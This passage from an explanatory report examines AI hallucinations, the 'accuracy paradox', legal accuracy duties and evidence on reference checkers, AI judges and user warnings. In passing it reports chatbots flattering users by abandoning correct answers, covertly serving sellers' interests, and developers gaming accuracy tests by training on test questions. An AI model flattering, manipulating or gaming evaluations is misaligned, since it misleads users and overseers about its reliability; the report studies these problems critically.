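But it is a weak basis for a general duty to tell the truth. The judges did not require Google to check its suggestions in advance, only to act once it knew that one violated someone's rights. They sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether Google had done enough. The vitamin C answer names nobody, so no one could complain as the businessman did. A duty to prevent such answers would require new legislation.

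Some parts of the duty would be much easier to write into law than others. Among the seven defects in Wachter and colleagues' definition of careless speech, an inspector can test for missing references, references that don't support the text, and inaccurate summaries. Identifying missing context or a one-sided choice of sources takes much more judgement. A law could begin with the testable defects and require reasonable efforts to reduce them, without punishing every mistake.

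### Can more accurate AI do more harm?

Li and colleagues warn that a law focused on accuracy could backfire. They describe an "accuracy paradox" in which people trust a more accurate system more and check it less, so its remaining errors become more dangerous. They argue that even if only 0.1% or 0.2% of answers were wrong, people in law or medicine would struggle to tell which ones. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, applies similar reasoning to Article 14 and concludes that more capable systems are harder to supervise.

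The argument is plausible for any single error, because a reader who has stopped checking is more likely to miss it. But more errors don't necessarily get through in total. If a share *e* of answers are wrong and readers catch a share *c* of those errors, the share of answers that are both wrong and uncaught is

*e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose *e* falls from 10% to 2%, so that 1,000 answers contain 20 errors instead of 100. Even if readers stop checking altogether, only 20 errors get through. That is more than before only if readers used to catch more than 80% of errors.

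| Share of errors caught before | Uncaught before, per 1,000 answers | Uncaught after, if nobody checks | Share readers must still catch to avoid an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 0% |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 0% |
| 80% | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| 90% | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 95% | 5 | 20 | 75% |

Most readers in the experiments caught far fewer than 80% of errors. People who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot rejected about 20% of its wrong answers, or 42% when they were paid and given feedback. Cohen and colleagues' participants corrected just under half of the AI's errors on law school admission questions, even with explanations. Readers like these would be better off with the more accurate system even if they stopped checking.

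The paradox is more concerning where people already check well. Suppose a law firm looks up every case and catches 95% of the invented ones. If the firm stops looking them up because it has a better research tool, uncaught errors rise from 5 to 20 per 1,000 citations. The firm should use the better tool and keep looking up the cases.

Small improvements are also risky. In general, uncaught errors can increase only if readers used to catch more than

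1 − (new error rate ÷ old error rate)

of them. If errors fall only from 10% to 8%, this threshold is just 20%. Readers who caught 42% of errors would have let through 58 per 1,000 answers before the change. If advertising then convinced them that the new version no longer needed checking, 80 would get through. The danger is therefore greatest when a system's reputation improves much faster than its accuracy, which is a good reason to make companies publish error rates that buyers can trust.

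The calculation counts errors per answer and gives them all equal weight. If a better chatbot attracts five times as many questions, the total number of uncaught errors may rise even though each answer is safer. The remaining errors may also be subtler or more harmful than the ones that disappeared. But people would have taken some of those extra questions to worse sources.

Li and colleagues don't oppose greater accuracy. They object to treating it as the only goal, and several of the other harms they list survive this test because they don't depend on errors:

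- Privacy: A model that becomes better at connecting scattered facts may identify someone whose name has been removed from a document. Here accuracy itself does the harm.
- Manipulation: A chatbot can recommend a product with the right name, price and link while serving the seller's interests. Li and colleagues also describe an experiment in which GPT-4, when it had personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters. An accuracy score would not reveal either problem.
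- Loss of skill: The better a tool is, the less people practise without it. Li and colleagues cite a study of 54 people in which those who wrote essays with a chatbot showed weaker brain connectivity and felt less ownership of the work. The study was small and did not vary the chatbot's accuracy, but the concern is reasonable.
- Uniformity: In a study of 293 writers, stories written with AI were more alike. Stories have no correct answer, so this is weak evidence about accuracy. On factual questions, agreement on the right answer is usually welcome.

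Their objections about flattery and badly spelled questions are weaker. A chatbot that changes a correct answer to please the user, or answers less well because of a typing error, has become less accurate. Developers can measure this by asking the same question while varying the user's stated opinion and the spelling. Unlike the harms in the list, these call for better accuracy tests rather than separate rules.

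### Objections to structural rules

A government that can punish untrue answers might also punish inconvenient ones, and China's rules, which combine accuracy with political values, show how close the two can be. Li and colleagues add that even procedural rules may push companies towards bland, "safer" answers if they focus too much on accuracy. Rules about sources reduce this danger because an inspector can check whether a linked page supports a claim without deciding whether the claim is true. Rules about error rates are more difficult because someone has to decide which answers are correct. A regulator could limit the test to settled matters, such as dates and standard drug doses, and have independent experts publish the answers afterwards. Wachter and colleagues' proposal is more open to this objection because officials would have to judge which sources count as representative.

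Free-speech law limits some rules more than others. In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals, so a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection simply because it is false. American courts have been more willing to let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their own services. A duty to publish an error rate would therefore probably survive a challenge more easily than a duty to present several viewpoints. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as anyone's protected speech.

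Another difficulty is that nobody agrees on how to measure grounding. OpenAI's hallucination test and the AA-Omniscience quiz produce very different error rates because their questions differ. But imperfect tests can still be useful. Official fuel tests don't match how people drive, but they let buyers compare cars. Companies can also cheat on tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. AI developers could similarly train a model on the questions in an official test, so regulators would need to keep the questions secret and replace them often.

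Companies may also respond to any rule by adding a disclaimer. Li and colleagues think that notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" protect the company more than the user. According to Wachter and colleagues, Google told users in its early Gemini notices to check answers with a built-in feature, then warned that the feature could also make mistakes and might point to a page that contradicted the answer. The warning was honest, but it left the checking to users. A law could prevent companies from relying on such warnings by giving them no credit for one until an experiment shows that it leads readers to reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.

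Cost is the strongest objection to applying every requirement to every developer. If an audit costs €500,000, a company with 100 million users pays half a cent per user, while one with 10,000 users pays €50. Heavy fixed costs could leave only a few large providers, whose users would all get the same mistakes. To limit this effect, the European Union's Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality management system and extends lower maximum fines to somewhat larger firms.

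Exempting small developers completely would also be a mistake, because a small company can sell a medical chatbot to a few hospitals and do serious harm. Checking whether references exist costs little, so even a small developer could reasonably do it. Lawmakers could reserve audits and reader experiments for systems with millions of users and systems that give advice that could injure someone if it is wrong.

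## What makes checking work better?

A program can look up a reference in a fraction of a second, but a person has to look again at everything it flags. Lookups also miss many failures, such as the real article about repainting the Eiffel Tower that didn't support the claim about green architecture. Each of these remedies addresses a different failure:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
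|---|---|---|
| Reference checkers | The source doesn't exist | The source exists but doesn't support the claim |
| Support checkers | The source doesn't support the claim | The source itself is wrong |
| Copying references from a database | The reference has wrong or missing details | The writer picked the wrong paper |
| Warnings, training and better displays | Readers accept answers they should question | Readers lack the knowledge to find the error |
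| Checks by institutions | Everyone assumes that someone else has checked | Errors outside the sample |

### Looking up references

A reference checker reads the title, authors, year and any DOI from each entry in a reference list. It searches catalogues such as Crossref and OpenAlex for these details, compares the closest record with the entry, and reports a match, a mismatch or no record found. Errors can occur at every step because software misreads PDFs, catalogues omit real papers, and a preprint may have a different date from the published version.

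Badalova and Mayr tried five such tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems ranging from a wrong DOI to a work that nobody could find.

| Tool | Problems caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

A high catch rate doesn't show that a checker can tell fabricated references from genuine ones. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that another checker flagged 94 of 100 fabricated references from a leading machine learning conference. The sample was small and included no genuine references, so a program that flagged every reference would have scored 100.

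### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 300 of 100,000 references are fabricated, close to the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central. Suppose also that a tool catches 95% of the fabricated references (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the real ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 fabricated references | 285 | 15 |
| 99,700 real references | 997 | 98,703 |

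Only 285 of the 1,282 flags, or 22%, are right. In general, if a share *p* of references are fabricated, the share of flags that are right is

*sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

where *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the share of real references that the tool wrongly flags. When *p* is very small, even a low *f* produces more false alarms than true ones.

The tool still saves time. At five minutes per reference, checking all 100,000 by hand would take about 8,300 hours, while checking only the flagged ones would take about 107. But an editor who acted on every flag without checking it would be wrong nearly four times out of five. The flags would be more accurate for manuscripts that arXiv's moderators reject, where about 2.2% of references are hallucinated, so 68% of flags would be right.

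A 1% false-alarm rate is optimistic. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested a DOI lookup and 12 language models answering from memory. The DOI lookup had the lowest false-alarm rate, 4.3%, but caught only 22% of the fabricated references. The worst model flagged 70% of the genuine ones. If 2% of references were fabricated, about one in every six to ten references flagged by the best of these tools would be fake.

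Models tend to flag papers they don't recognise. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references in the main test and 76% in a set from 2024 and 2025. Access to databases raised the share of fakes it caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised its false-alarm rate in the main test from 41% to 48%. Kim and colleagues found that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it.

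Treating a citation as fake because one database lacks it is a poor rule, since every database has gaps. If each of three databases independently lacks 5% of real papers, 14% of real papers will be missing from at least one, but only about one in 8,000 will be missing from all three. In practice the gaps overlap, because a small journal may appear in none of them.

Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every source lacks it or its details conflict, and sending uncertain cases to a person. However, this rule lets through a fabricated reference that has a record in one database, and Zhao and colleagues warn that such records could undermine detection as they accumulate. *Hallucination Detector* suggests searching several databases because a fake is less likely to match them all. A reference that appears in some databases but not others therefore needs a person's judgement.

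The best result in *HALLMARK* came from a two-stage system, in which a rule-based program settled the clear cases and passed the rest to a language model. The system caught 99% of the fake references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. Kim and colleagues call this an upper bound, because they developed the rule-based program alongside the test. Even with this accuracy, only about one in 13 of the references it flagged in the example of 100,000 would be fake.

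### A real source for the wrong claim

The same problem arises with numbers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers by AI agents that had run their own experiments, and labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched for the number in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these.

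Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around each number with the result the number is attributed to. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 were traceable to the right result. But it approved only 23% of all the claims, and people could trace most of the others too. A language model given the same evidence approved more of the sound numbers, but also about three times as many misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using both, and treating a number that fails as unchecked rather than false.

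Two main kinds of tool check whether a source supports a claim in ordinary prose. An entailment model is a small program trained to detect whether a statement follows from a given text. An AI judge is a general language model given the claim, instructions to look for errors and, ideally, the source.

A judge checking an answer needs to see the sources behind it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that had retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It answered that the passages didn't give enough information, although one of them gave a price per square foot. A judge found nothing wrong with this cautious answer in three attempts without the passages, but found the mistake when it could see them.

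Across 1,100 claims, three judges averaged 57% to 59% accuracy on supported and unsupported claims without the source, and 78% to 80% with it. Guessing would give 50%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but was hardly more accurate without the source.

Kumar and colleagues also built a "structural judge", which combines many decisions by an entailment model into a graph linking claims to evidence. On 390 answers written from retrieved documents or data, it found 92.7% of the marked errors, while a language model found 91.5%. It also raised fewer false alarms, with 5.6 per error-free answer against 7.5. But on news summaries, it flagged 96% of the bad ones and 92% of the good ones. If half the summaries were bad, only 51% of its flags would be right. The entailment model treated the summaries' paraphrases of their sources as unsupported.

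A bad checker can also make text worse if a model revises its answer in response. In one test, a model's initial text met 84% of a set of writing requirements. This fell to 70% after the model revised using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the requirements, but rose to 87% when the model was instead told to revise without feedback.

### How reliable are AI judges?

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources. One claim cited a relevant textbook but contradicted it, describing the Taylor series in calculus as a finite sum when the textbook calls it infinite. The differences between judges in assessing whether sources supported claims were small enough to be due to chance, even though the most expensive judge cost about 49 times as much as the cheapest.

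Some judges were too lenient, however, and others too strict. Other studies show the same variation. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge was more lenient than researchers in 85% of their disagreements. The judge in *NewsBench* (2026) tended to reject news claims that experts had accepted. A fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found 60% of them correct or at least arguable. One rejected claim, for example, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the judge's apparent errors were really mistakes by the experts or disagreements among them.

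*GANDR* (2026) reports that 80% of a checker's flags on legal answers were right and that the checker caught 87.5% of the claims that needed attention. The two law-trained people who made the reference labels also worked on the project, which may have biased their labels.

Tools that check whether a source supports a claim also depend on tools that check whether the source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that the first kind can fail without warning when the web address is invented. It therefore makes sense to confirm that the source exists, retrieve it, and then test the claim.

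AI judges are more trustworthy for estimating error rates than for accusing anyone of a particular error. In *LLMpedia* (2026), an AI judge had labeled 99 claims as supported, refuted or undecided, with 33 in each category. An expert disagreed with some individual verdicts but reached similar totals of 37, 24 and 38. The judge's errors won't cancel out if it is consistently lenient, so an auditor should first compare its verdicts with people's on a sample.

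### Copying references instead of writing them

Avoiding bad references is better than catching them later. Without web search, models are very unreliable sources of references. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, collected 17,443 references from four older models, and their software could confirm at most 47.5% of any model's references. Asking for papers from a particular range of years lowered the share that could be confirmed.

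Search helps, but less than one might expect. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the title and authors for each of 931 papers and asked for full references. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Most errors were omissions, such as a missing issue number, and only 1.8% of details were invented. Accuracy was 92.7% for famous papers and 65.0% for recent ones, which suggests the models still relied heavily on memory.

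The researchers then added a separate step in which a program looked up each paper in a bibliographic database and the model revised its reference to match the record. This raised the share of fully correct references to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been right. When the model had to search, look up and write in a single step, it introduced errors into 4.8% of them.

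The lookup fully corrected 57.9% of references that had one or two wrong details, but only 14.3% of those that mostly described a different paper. The second figure is rough because it comes from just 14 references.

### Do warnings and training help?

General warnings are the easiest remedy to add, but the evidence for them is the weakest. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review a randomized trial in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not significantly change how much the students followed its advice.

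*The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests two reasons why general warnings may not work. People stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, and some may take it as a sign that the system is honest. Labels that name a specific danger may not work either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but did not reliably reduce its effect on them. That study concerned personal advice, so it is only indirect evidence about factual errors.

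A warning may reduce overreliance without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. If someone accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a warning lowers both figures by 20 points, they accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found a similar pattern when 400 people answered logic and estimation questions, saw an AI's advice, and answered again. A disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer all reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve people's choice of when to rely on the AI.

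People seem to check AI outputs better when they have more specific information. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which telling people where an AI tended to fail helped them find its errors in three kinds of task. They also conclude that links to sources reduce reliance on wrong answers by making checking easier.

The evidence on training is thin. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a short workshop made middle-school pupils less willing to accept vague prompts and more likely to ask follow-up questions. These habits are useful, but they are not the same as catching false answers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a model in training afterwards rated their own knowledge of AI higher than a comparison group did. Their trust in AI fell by about as much as the comparison group's, so the role-play probably didn't cause the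 drop.

### Answering first and pointing to evidence

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's makes it harder for them to adopt the AI's answer without thinking. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on nutrition decisions, designs that forced people to think, including one that asked for their own decision first, reduced overreliance on the AI compared with simple explanations. People tended to like the most effective designs least.

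*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it tested, on 214 people, prompts that made them examine an AI's plan for a piece of writing. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most without adding mental effort, but people thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful. Companies that choose designs by user ratings may therefore reject the more effective ones.

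In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) combined answering first with explanations in a trivia tournament. Teams agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%, while an AI chosen at random was right 59.4% of the time. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question were associated with a 12% increase in appropriate switching.

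The tournament had only 23 players, all experienced, and the explanations were not randomly assigned, so better AI systems may simply have cited more clues. Every team answered first, so the results don't measure how much answering first helped. It may have a drawback, because people can become attached to their first answer. When a team was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team rejected the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

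Matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence also helped in earlier experiments, as did giving people payment and feedback. An advantage of pointing to evidence is that readers can use it without first learning the system's track record.

### Checks inside institutions

The best time to check a reference is before submission. An author who has read the source can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, but the same false alarm at a journal may delay the paper and put its author under suspicion. According to Kim and colleagues, the machine learning conference ICLR screened its 2026 submissions automatically and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations, but reported a significant false-positive rate. If authors ran the same screening first, the organisers would have fewer flags to investigate.

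Whether a source supports a claim is harder to check in advance, and a court's disclosure form or a journal's threat of rejection doesn't ensure that anyone checks. An institution could make one named person responsible for each document and ask them to record which sources they opened and which passage supports each important claim. This would address the failure in South Africa, where several people approved a reference list that nobody had checked. There seems to be no trial of whether this reduces errors, and an overworked person could still sign without checking.

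A reviewer who can't check everything can check a random sample. The chance of finding at least one fictitious reference depends on how many there are:

| Document | References | Fictitious | Checked at random | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African immigration white paper | 148 | 102 | 3 | 97% |
| South African draft AI policy | 67 | 6 | 10 | 64% |
| South African draft AI policy | 67 | 6 | 20 | 89% |
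| A paper with one fabricated reference | 40 | 1 | 10 | 25% |

Checking a sample of references would quickly have exposed the white paper, but sampling is likely to miss a single bad reference, and most affected scientific papers contain only one or two. Sampling works better for checking whether sources support the claims they are cited for, because reading every source would take too long. A random sample also provides an estimate of the error rate for the whole institution.

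### Who pays for checking?

AI saves the writer time, but much of the checking falls to editors, opposing lawyers and readers. If 1,000 readers each spend five minutes checking a claim, they spend about 83 hours in total, when the author could have checked it in five minutes. False alarms also take up authors' time, especially for those who cite new papers or small journals that databases cover badly.

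AI and other software have probably reduced the work of checking each reference faster than AI has increased the number of references, even if every researcher's output grew by the 36% to 60% that Kusumegi and colleagues found. In the example of 100,000 references, the tool cuts human checking time by almost 99%. Even if it wrongly flagged half of the genuine references, as RefChecker did, it would still cut that time by nearly half.

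If a checker as cautious as the one by Alfaqeeh and colleagues approved 23% of claims as supported, people would still have to check the other 77%. With 36% more papers, they would have about 5% more claims to check than before anyone used AI, and with 60% more papers, about 23% more. AI judges could do some of that work, but they would approve more unsupported claims. A journal that wanted people to check every remaining claim would need more of its reviewers' time or fewer submissions.
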